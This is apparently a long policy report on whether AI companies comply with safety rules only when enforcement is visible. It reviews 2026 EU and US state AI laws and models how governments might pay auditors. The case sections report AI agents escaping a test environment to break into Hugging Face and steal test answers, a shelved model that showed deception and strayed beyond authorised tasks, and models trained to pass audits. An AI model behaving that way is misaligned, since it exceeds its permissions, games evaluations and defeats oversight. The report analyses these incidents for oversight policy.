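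Because firms were chosen for inspection at random, this is the best evidence here that inspections make firms safer. It is weaker evidence for conditional compliance, because a visit could reduce injuries in two ways. The visit may have persuaded managers that the agency was more likely to catch them than they had thought, which would lead a conditional complier to improve safety. The inspector may also have pointed out a hazard that managers had overlooked and were glad to fix. We would expect a firm to relax again after inspections stopped if it had improved for the first reason, but not if it had improved for the second.

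### Firms that do more than the law requires

Many firms do far more than the law requires, whereas a company that cared only about the expected penalty would do just enough to comply. In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) studied water pollution from 251 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 28 US states, using 14 years of monthly data between 1990 and 2004. They looked at organic waste, measured by the oxygen that microbes use to break it down, and suspended solids. The average mill discharged 38 percent of the organic waste its permit allowed and 31 percent of the solids. In a typical month, about 1 percent of mills broke a limit.

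The mills responded to enforcement, even though they looked like firms that are safe whether or not anyone is watching. In the year after a state fined one mill, the others in that state cut their discharges of organic waste by about 6 percent and of solids by about 8 percent. Both cleaner and dirtier mills reduced their pollution. For organic waste, the reduction equaled 2.6 percent of the legal limit at the cleaner end of the range and 4.1 percent at the dirtier end.

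Only 39 relevant fines in the whole period produced this effect, and half of them were for $9,000 or less. Shimshack and Ward think that a mill that sees its regulator punish a neighbour concludes that it might be next. Nobody asked the mills what they believed, but this reasoning would be close to the way a conditional complier interprets observed effort.

Shimshack and Ward found that mills well within their limits worry about fines largely because bad luck can still push them over. Mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature, acidity and many other conditions, so discharges vary unpredictably from month to month. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills that were usually below half the limit. Mills therefore aim low to leave room for a bad month, and they leave more room when a fine seems likelier. The same equipment removes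 organic waste and solids, so caution about organic waste reduces solids as well.

The mills reported their own discharges, which is an obvious weakness. But employees who falsified the reports risked prison, and the reported figures did not change detectably when inspectors were present. The fines were also not random, but when the researchers shuffled them among the mills, the effect almost disappeared.

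A recent fine lowered discharges by about 2.4 percent of the legal limit, on average, while the mills were already more than 60 percent below it. Most of that margin must have other causes, or reflect background enforcement that never went away. Shimshack and Ward cite several possible causes from earlier research, including customers who prefer cleaner products, pressure from local communities and investment in anticipation of stricter rules. So over-compliance does not prove that a firm ignores its regulator, but the effect of fines does not show that these mills would have broken the law as soon as enforcement weakened either.

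The number of inspections in the previous year made no detectable difference to the mills' average discharges. In an earlier article, Shimshack and Ward (2005) similarly found that an extra fine improved compliance much more than an extra inspection did, and that non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. In the Oregon survey, by contrast, more firms said that they had acted on news of inspections than on news of penalties. The California experiment also found a clear benefit from inspections. One possible reason for the difference is that the mills already reported to their regulator every month, so it learned little from a visit, while a workplace inspector might find hazards that nobody had reported.

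### What carries over to AI

The restaurant studies are probably the closest match. Health inspectors look for conditions that make illness more likely, without waiting for customers to fall ill. An auditor of an AI company could likewise check whether it ran its safety tests, secured its model weights and acted on the results. If AI companies behave like restaurants, advance warning of an audit will matter most for measures they can switch on quickly. A company could assign more people to watch for misuse during the week of an audit, but it couldn't produce six months of missing safety research in that time, just as a coal plant can't easily stop for one day in six.

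Tests of AI systems can fail in the same way as the tests in the Volkswagen case. A developer that knows exactly which questions an auditor will ask can train a model to do well on them without changing its ordinary behaviour. A team that works hard to improve a test score can also do this without intending to deceive anyone. Thompson and colleagues could take the cars away and measure them in normal use, which is how they discovered the difference from the test results. An AI auditor would similarly need to examine the system that customers use, under conditions that neither the developer nor the system could easily recognise as a test.

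The greatest difference is in how often anyone can measure the harm. Zou could detect a gap of 1.6 percent because a satellite recorded the air around hundreds of sites every day for 13 years. Rare catastrophes can't be measured daily. Suppose that each of five AI companies has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year if it takes safety measures, and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't (again, invented figures). Over ten years, the chance of seeing no disaster at all would be about 61 percent if all five took the measures and 36 percent if none did. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the companies were taking them. Even one disaster would not settle the question, and that evidence would come too late to help the victims.

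There are also too few AI companies for researchers to average over hundreds of workplaces, as Levine and colleagues did. Researchers would have to study precautions and near misses instead, and data on those depend more on what companies choose to record.

Firms whose conduct isn't measured also have one less reason to do more than the law requires. The mills kept a margin because an unlucky month could push their readings over the limit. When an AI company skips a safety test, usually nothing visible happens, so its regulator has nothing to fine and other companies have no news to learn from. Fear of the disaster itself might still lead a company to keep a margin, though in the race model that motive is often too weak.

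Everyday faults in AI products, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, are more like pollution, because they happen often enough for outsiders to count. The evidence from other industries applies most directly to these faults. A conditional complier might therefore build an excellent record on them while neglecting precautions against catastrophe, where lapses would be much harder to see.

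## Do AI companies behave this way?

A conditional complier responds to the enforcement it can see, so checking whether AI developers behave this way starts with when enforcement became visible to them. They could see little of it for most of the industry's short history. That changed in 2026, when California's law on advanced AI took effect in January and the European Union gained the power to fine developers in August.

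### The enforcement companies can see in late 2026

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must keep technical records, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological attacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

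The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported in July. It can restrict access to a model and fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

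The people who would use these powers are few. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, gives a total of 145 for the AI Office, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

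The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some later reports follow a post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, on the weekend of 29 August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received the requests. There are 36 evaluators, about one for each company.

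The Commission did not name the recipients, so a company can only guess whether its rivals received questions. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send requests to some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Whether a company received a formal request is therefore a poor guide to how closely the Commission is watching it.

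In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during the companies' own tests. By October the EU was investigating both, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), but it was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing. MLex (2026) explained that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. If the exemption applies here, the AI Office would have no authority over some of the riskiest work, however many inspectors it hired.

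Three US states have also passed laws aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office that can write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois went further by requiring a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

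| Law | Start of enforcement | Main ways to detect a breach | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | Document requests, model tests, interviews, complaints | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Company reports, whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Company reports, a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million |
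| Illinois | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Company reports, whistleblowers, yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's is the only one of the three state laws now in force, and it has no provision for audits. Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines, though safety staff can go to court if a company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the law, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims, and concludes that California still needs to strengthen its means of evaluation.

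The fines themselves would affect only some decisions. In the earlier example, a set of safety tests cost a company $60 million, including the cost of delay. A $1 million fine would not make those tests worthwhile even if detection were certain, though it could easily persuade a company to publish a document. So a company that cared only about the fine would meet California's cheap duties and skip the expensive ones.

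The EU's maximum fine is much higher, but at 3 percent of annual turnover it equals only about 11 days of revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a release by a month costs a company a tenth of a month's sales, or about 0.8 percent of its annual turnover. The company would then accept the delay if it thought the chance of the full fine was above 28 percent. If the delay cost half a month's sales, it would cost more than the maximum fine, so the fine alone could never be enough to make the company wait. The threat of losing access to the European market might be enough, so the power to restrict a model could matter more than the fine.

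A company also has to judge whether authorities would dare to use these powers. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences, Soares reports. Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A company may therefore expect less enforcement even if the regulator's staff and legal powers stay the same.

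### A year of duties without enforcement

The EU's duties for AI companies applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. This is close to a natural experiment, because the duties stayed the same while the power to enforce them changed. An always safe company would have met its duties from the start and changed nothing when enforcement began. An always unsafe company would have ignored the burdensome duties throughout. A conditional complier would have put off burdensome measures until enforcement was near, then adopted them only if it thought the AI Office could tell they were missing.

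Most large developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice before the Commission could fine anyone. The code gives companies a way to show that they comply. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The early signatures seem to be only weak evidence against conditional compliance, because signing required little of companies and brought some benefit. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office had announced that it would spend the first year helping developers to comply, particularly those that adhered to the Code. The testing and security work that the Code describes is more demanding, and a signature doesn't show whether a company is doing it. Meta's refusal to sign doesn't show that the company is unsafe either, because a developer may meet the same duties in another way.

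Companies also published safety documents during that year. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a report on a new model's abilities and safeguards, appeared in February, six months before the AI Office could have demanded anything. But California had begun to require such reports a month earlier, so state law gave OpenAI a reason to publish one.

The clearest examples of withholding involve access and incidents. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, Stan reported. Virkkunen had pointed out that access would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe. A conditional complier that looked ahead would have agreed at about this time, whereas an always safe company might have agreed sooner and an always unsafe one later, if at all. However, a careful company might also take months to agree on how outsiders would keep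 a powerful model secure. The dates fit conditional compliance but don't show that the approaching deadline changed Anthropic's decision.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission was in talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That was two days before its powers began, so the Commission could not yet compel the companies, but they knew it soon could.

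Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says the regulator's approach has changed since August. Supervision had been very cooperative, but the regulator assumed in its August requests that developers had used the year to prepare their documents and decide whether their models posed systemic risks. If the answers become public, they could show which companies had the documents ready and which wrote them after the requests arrived. That would be better evidence than signatures, although it would still be more about records than safety work.

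One problem with the experiment is that companies knew the enforcement date long in advance. A safety team takes months to build, so a conditional complier that expected strong enforcement in August 2026 would have started work well before then. Its gradual changes would look much like those of a conscientious company that was still learning. In Bova's model, by contrast, companies react to the auditor they face at the time.

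Developers also have until August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were already on the market in August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini, so a company that neglected the paperwork for an older model during the year may have broken no rule. The break-ins became public only days before the powers took effect, which gave every developer another reason to improve security just when a response to enforcement should have appeared.

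### Three cases that fit the hypothesis

The first dispute over SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sherwood News reported that it was the first model OpenAI had released with a "high capability" rating for cybersecurity, which meant the company's own tests suggested people could use it for sophisticated cyberattacks. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law.

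The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards for a model with this rating, against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. According to Fortune (2026), the company replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had written in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for long periods without supervision.

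If the Midas Project was right, an always safe company would have added the safeguards before the release. An always unsafe company would have gone ahead without them, and so would a conditional complier, since no auditor was due to visit and the fine was at most $1 million per violation. If OpenAI was right, there was no lapse, and an always safe company could have done the same.

The timing counts somewhat against OpenAI, because it clarified the rule in the same document that announced the first model to trigger that rule. But a company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to print its interpretation next to the high rating. The Midas Project could find the discrepancy by comparing public documents, which takes little effort. This check would miss a company whose documents were consistent with each other but not with its practice.

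X's limits on its chatbot Grok look more like conditional compliance at first. In January 2026, as described earlier, Musk's company xAI announced that it would block sexualised images of real people in places where they are illegal. The European Commission opened a formal investigation later that month (Armangau and Mc Mahon, 2026, *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*). A conditional complier would have blocked such images where it expected a capable authority to act. An always safe company would probably have blocked them everywhere before anyone complained, and an always unsafe one would not have restricted the tool.

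But the announced policy depends on what the law forbids, not on how strongly anyone enforces it, so it is consistent with a company that obeys whatever law exists and does nothing more. Public anger may also have prompted the policy, since the announcement came after protests and before the Commission's formal investigation.

The EU has since banned AI systems that make explicit sexual material of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office enforces the AI Act's prohibitions for systems built into very large online platforms, so it already has the power to act. Because the ban and the power to enforce it arrived together, either could be the cause if Grok now changes in Europe.

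The third case is the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In a letter from several US states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated.

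That failure is at least as likely to have come from neglect as from strategy. Conditional compliance matters most for burdensome measures, and checking the environment would probably have taken little effort compared with the trouble that followed. A company in a hurry might still skip easy checks because they take time or because nobody is assigned to do them. The incident therefore doesn't show that OpenAI weighed the chance of getting caught.

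After the incident, OpenAI published an account and let outside researchers investigate, which went beyond what the state said the law required. A California official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it happens outside tests designed to produce it.

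The researchers, from the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days up to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website.

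An always safe company would probably disclose both incidents and allow a broad investigation. A conditional complier would disclose what others were likely to reveal and keep investigators away from whatever the regulator could not see. Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in. An always unsafe company might do the same as a conditional complier if its victim could speak out. The limits on the researchers look like an attempt to control what outsiders could detect, but lawyers might advise a careful company to set similar limits if it expected lawsuits. OpenAI may also have been unaware of the German website when it published its account.

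OpenAI later called for a stronger SB 53, although its leaders had opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that required yearly outside audits. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. This change of position doesn't settle the matter either. A conditional complier can sincerely want a strong auditor if its rivals would face the same one. It might have opposed the earlier bill because it thought the audits would be weak, costly or unfair to Californian companies, but a company that put safety first could have had the same doubts.

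### Two cases that seem to contradict it

OpenAI has also held back a model without an order from any public authority. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

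An always unsafe company would have released the model, unless it feared that the faults would drive customers away. An always safe company would have held it back, but by September a conditional complier also had good reasons to. The AI Office had sent its first requests a month earlier. California's attorney general had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and other states had written to the company. The reported faults resembled those that had just caused a scandal, so another incident would have been unusually hard to excuse.

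Some invented probabilities show how little the decision helps to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose an observer initially thinks the three strategies equally likely. Given the test results and the visible enforcement, the observer puts the chance of shelving the model at 50 percent for an always safe company, 40 percent for a conditional complier and 5 percent for an always unsafe one. After the decision, the probabilities of the three strategies become about 53, 42 and 5 percent. The case is then strong evidence against the always unsafe strategy but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI would have done the same in a year without investigations.

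The voluntary safety frameworks date from a time with less enforcement. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted and published such frameworks as good practice. In a press release, the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, described it as turning voluntary commitments by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal ones. A conditional complier that considered only the current chance of a fine would have had no reason to make these commitments.

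Companies published safety frameworks when they could have stayed silent, which is probably the best evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Writing a serious framework takes expert time, and publishing it gives critics a standard to hold the company to. Some of the people who wrote these frameworks surely wanted to prevent disasters, and a desire to satisfy regulators would not explain all of the early work on dangerous capabilities.

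But a framework puts off much of the burden on a company, because promised safeguards aren't required until a model reaches some dangerous ability. That happened for OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the dispute over what the company had promised began within days. Frameworks can also let companies loosen their commitments. OpenAI's, as noted earlier, allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

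Companies may also have published frameworks because they expected laws. A developer that writes a reasonable policy early can hope to persuade legislators that strict rules are unnecessary, or that they should copy its policy. A conditional complier with some foresight would do this in response to future enforcement. California built its law around company frameworks, which suggests that the effort would have been worthwhile, though it doesn't show that anyone planned it.

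SB 53 gives companies a new reason to be careful about what they promise. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, while one that promised less may do the same thing without breaking any rule. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) presents holding developers to their safety commitments as the benefit of such laws. The same rule could lead a conditional complier to make those commitments weaker or vaguer. If companies started writing vaguer frameworks after January 2026, that would be a worrying sign, though lawyers might also prefer vague wording just to avoid accidental violations.

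### Why the motive remains hidden

The companies faced many pressures at once, especially in the summer of 2026. Between late July and the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins, the EU's powers took effect, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, and the AI Office sent its first requests. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. A company that became more careful in those months could have been responding to any of these events, or to finding that its own models were harder to contain than it had thought.

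Evidence about what the companies believed is also missing. Conditional compliance means that a company acts on its estimate of how likely violations are to be detected, and none of the public documents in these cases contains such an estimate. Volkswagen's reasoning became clear only after investigators learned what its engineers had decided and why. An AI company's internal messages might show that managers asked whether the AI Office would notice a missing test, or that nobody had raised the question.

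A company may also have several motives at once. Its safety staff could want to delay a model because they think it is dangerous, its lawyers because a regulator has just asked questions, and its sales staff because customers would complain about the faults. If all three groups support the delay, no one has to decide which reason was enough, and even people inside the company may not know whether it would have delayed the model without the regulator.

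Finally, the cases that reach the public are a biased sample. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because a watchdog could compare two documents, and Grok's images appeared on a public platform. A skipped test that led to no visible harm would probably have produced no news. Conditional compliance would produce such lapses under weak enforcement, so their absence from the news is poor evidence that they are rare. In August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was still "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law.

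## How does conditional compliance change the auditor's own effort?

So far, this report has treated auditors as either strong or weak. But an auditing firm chooses whether to pay for good tools and experienced staff, and conditional compliance can make that a bad investment. When companies see a strong auditor, they behave, so the auditor finds nothing. If the government pays the auditor only for violations found, the auditor has spent a lot and earned nothing, and it will probably spend less next year. The companies then notice and start cutting corners again.

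Bova compares two ways for a government to pay private auditors. Adversarial incentives, which Bova called bounty incentives in a 2023 preprint, pay an auditor only when it catches an unsafe company. Vigilant incentives pay every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. The government in the model can't tell strong auditors from weak ones in advance, so it can't pay the strong ones more. A flat payment wouldn't help either, because weak auditors would collect it too and still have lower costs.

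### What an auditor earns

In the model's main example, a strong auditor earns 1 less than a weak one before any government payment, because good auditing costs more than companies will pay for it. The government pays 1.2 per company. A strong auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, and a weak one never does. An auditor's profit then depends on its clients' strategy.

| Clients | Adversarial, strong auditor | Adversarial, weak auditor | Vigilant, strong auditor | Vigilant, weak auditor |
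|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With adversarial incentives and conditionally safe clients, a strong auditor loses 1 because there is nobody to catch. No bounty, however large, would help, because the auditor would never collect it. A larger bounty does help when every client is unsafe. The strong auditor then collects it 60 percent of the time, so a bounty of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of good auditing, but a bounty of 2 gives a profit of 0.2.

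Vigilant incentives reverse the result for these clients. The strong auditor keeps its payment of 1.2 and has 0.2 left after its costs. The weak auditor fails to detect that its clients are unsafe, so the government takes its payment back.

The same comparison gives the smallest payment that works. Let g be the payment, r_h and r_l the profits of a strong and a weak auditor before it, and p_l the weak auditor's detection rate. A strong auditor with conditionally safe clients earns r_h + g. A weak one earns r_l + g·p_l². (Bova squares the detection rate, presumably because two companies are racing and the auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both.) Being strong is more profitable when

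g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

The numerator is the cost gap between strong and weak auditing, which is 1 here. If weak auditors never catch anyone, any payment above 1 is enough. If they catch 30 percent of unsafe companies, the payment has to exceed 1.10, and at 50 percent, 1.33. Attracting strong auditors costs more when weak ones catch more unsafe companies, because the weak ones then lose their payment less often.

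Vigilant incentives reward good auditing only if companies would misbehave without it. In the bottom row of the table, where clients are always safe, a weak auditor keeps the full 1.2 because there is no unsafe conduct for it to miss, while a strong one keeps only 0.2.

### How an industry moves between six states

Bova uses the imitation model described earlier to find out how often this happens. The model assumes that auditors and companies experiment so rarely that a new choice either spreads to the whole group or disappears before anyone tries another. So most of the time, all 50 auditors are of the same quality and all 50 companies follow the same strategy. With two kinds of auditor and three strategies for companies, there are six such states.

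Strategies spread as members of the group repeatedly compare themselves with one another. One member copies another's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is the learning rate. With β at 0.02, the value in the published figures, a company copies a rival that earns 11 more about 55 percent of the time, and one that earns 110 more about 90 percent of the time. Companies sometimes copy a less successful rival too, so a bad strategy can spread by chance.

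From this, one can calculate the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over a group of Z members:

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β·F_j)), summed over j from 1 to Z − 1.

Here F_j adds up the newcomer's advantage in earnings when one member follows its strategy, when two do, and so on up to j. If the strategy has no advantage, every term in the sum is 1, which gives the 1 in 50 chance mentioned earlier. With the company payoffs from the earlier example and weak auditors, one unsafe company among 49 safe ones has a 23 percent chance of converting the whole industry, while one safe company among 49 unsafe ones has less than a one in a billion chance. When auditors are strong, the safe company's chance rises to about 23 percent.

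The likely next step from each state follows from these payoffs and the auditors' own.

| Auditors | Companies | Conduct | Likely next step, adversarial | Likely next step, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Always unsafe | Unsafe | Companies become safe, or auditors become weak | Same |
| Strong | Always safe | Safe | Auditors become weak | Auditors become weak |
| Strong | Conditionally safe | Safe | Auditors become weak | Slow drift to always safe |
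| Weak | Always safe | Safe | Companies become unsafe or conditionally safe | Same |
| Weak | Conditionally safe | Unsafe | Slow drift to always unsafe | Auditors become strong |
| Weak | Always unsafe | Unsafe | Slow drift to conditionally safe | Slow drift to conditionally safe |

Under adversarial incentives, the industry always ends up with weak auditors and unsafe companies. It then drifts between the last two states without any change in conduct. Bova found that in the dilemma zone, auditors didn't invest in quality and companies were as unsafe as they would have been without auditors.

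Under vigilant incentives, the industry cycles. When auditors are strong and companies are conditionally safe, the companies may drift to being always safe without anyone noticing. Auditors then earn more from weak auditing, so they give up on quality. This makes cutting corners profitable, and the companies become either always unsafe or conditionally safe, with equal probability. If they become conditionally safe, auditors soon gain by investing in quality again. If they become always unsafe, nothing improves until they become conditionally safe by chance, because a strong auditor loses money on clients it can't deter.

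The industry stays for long in only two of these states, strong auditors with conditionally safe companies and weak auditors with always unsafe ones, because it can leave them only by drift. Both last about equally long, but the industry enters the unsafe state in only about half of its cycles. If all the other steps were instant, companies would be safe roughly two-thirds of the time. The true share depends on how quickly auditors copy each other, but by this rough estimate, even the better scheme could leave long unsafe periods.

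Oddly, the trouble starts when companies become more trustworthy. Conditionally safe companies keep their auditors honest, because they punish a lazy auditor by lapsing.

Large AI companies and the firms that audit them may plan ahead more than this model assumes. Planning ahead makes no difference under adversarial incentives, because an auditor that thinks ahead will still stay weak. It should help under vigilant incentives, because an auditor that knows its clients are safe only because it is strong has no reason to relax.

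However, the auditor can't know this, because always-safe and conditionally safe companies look the same to a strong auditor. Let q be the auditor's estimate of the probability that its clients are conditionally safe. Staying strong earns it 0.2 either way. Becoming weak earns it 1.2 if the clients are always safe and nothing if they aren't, which averages 1.2 × (1 − q). So it stays strong only if q is above 83 percent. After ten quiet years, many auditors would be less sure than that. A payment of 2 would lower that threshold to 50 percent, which is an argument for paying more than the minimum.

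Vigilant incentives work less well in a market of 10 AI companies because chance has more influence in a small group. With strong auditors and the payoffs in the example, a single unsafe company makes 49 safe ones unsafe about 3 times in 100,000, but it makes 9 safe ones unsafe about 1 time in 20. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors, which Bova expects would lead to fewer strong auditors in a small market.

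### How much to pay and how much to catch

In Bova's simulations, average welfare jumps once the payment passes 1, the cost gap, and falls again if the payment gets too high. Welfare in the basic model means the companies' earnings. A high payment keeps auditors strong even where they can't deter anyone, and they then slow down companies that would earn more as a group by taking the risk. Bova calls this overregulation. The payoffs above imply that auditors would stay strong with always unsafe clients only if the payment were above about 2.8, but Bova reports this at a payment of 2.

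The best detection rate in the baseline is around 0.6. At lower rates, some companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. At much higher rates, auditors make companies safe even where the companies would be better off collectively if they took the risk. Two choices in the calculation help explain the surprising result that catching more can be worse.

The first, as before, is that harm to the public doesn't count. Bova says that large public harm would justify higher detection rates and larger payments. The other is that the average treats every disaster risk from 0 to 1 and every speed advantage from 1 to 5 as equally likely. The dilemma zone covers only about 27 percent of these combinations. In about 60 percent of them, companies earn more as a group by skipping safety, so strong auditing was bound to look costly. Someone who thought that skipping safety brought only a small speed advantage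 would get a different answer. In practice, faults in new technology are so hard to catch that few auditors will need to worry about catching too many, and Bova also advises aiming for as high a detection rate as possible.

A government might combine the two schemes, paying auditors a retainer plus a bonus for each catch. Bova found that vigilant incentives still worked, though slightly less well, when 10 percent of the money went to bounties. At 20 percent the system collapsed, because taking that share from a total of 1.2 leaves 0.96 for the vigilant part, which is less than the cost gap of 1. A total of 1.3 would leave 1.04, enough to make strong auditing worthwhile again. In this model, a small bounty does harm only by using up money without encouraging anyone to invest.

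Reputation can work like a bounty. If an auditor's reputation and future business depend on how many scandals it has uncovered, it has the same problem when its clients behave. Software companies' bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, are different because the company offers the reward itself and usually isn't punished for the flaw. Bova warns that they could turn into adversarial incentives if a regulator penalised companies for what the outsiders found. Auditors paid per catch also have a reason to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when real ones are rare.

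Instead of paying auditors more, a government could fine those whose negligence let a disaster happen. Bova found that a large enough penalty eliminated weak auditing except where the risk was very low. The fine could be much smaller than one that would deter an AI company, because an auditor doesn't stand to win the race. But in the example, even a strong auditor misses 40 percent of unsafe companies. If it risked a ruinous fine for an honest mistake, it might leave the business.

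Another possibility is to adjust the reward as conduct changes. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in training AI models. One model, the solver, writes an answer, and another, the auditor, decides whether to flag it for a more thorough check. Stronger penalties for the solver can weaken the auditing, because as more of the solver's answers are good, the auditor gains less from checking and risks more false alarms. The paper proposes a program that keeps changing both models' rewards while they learn. In a test on programming tasks, it reduced the solver's false answers by up to 52 percent. The program could try many reward schemes and measure the results, but a government would get perhaps one attempt every few years and would struggle to tell whether it had worked.

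### Who notices what the auditor missed?

Vigilant incentives work only if the government discovers unsafe conduct that an auditor missed. The basic model assumes that the government always discovers it. If the government discovers only some misses, a weak auditor keeps its payment more often, so the payment has to be higher. If weak auditors catch nobody and the cost gap is 1, the payment must exceed 1 divided by the government's chance of discovering a miss. If that chance is 50 percent, the payment must be above 2, and if it is 10 percent, the payment must be above 10. The payment of 1.2 in the example is enough only if the government discovers more than about 83 percent of misses.

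This is a demanding condition, because a government that could discover most unsafe conduct by itself would hardly need auditors. Its one advantage is that it can act later, after an accident or a leak has revealed what the auditor should have seen. But some failures never cause an accident, and companies don't always tell the authorities about those that do. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, to the EU's AI Office, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents companies must report. If the AI Office paid auditors in this way, it could take back money only for failures it had heard of.

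Good auditing also makes auditors harder to judge. If it deters most unsafe conduct, there will be few incidents, and a lucky weak auditor will have the same record as a strong one. Bova suggests checking whether auditors spot smaller departures from good practice, but warns that skill at finding small faults may not carry over to large ones.

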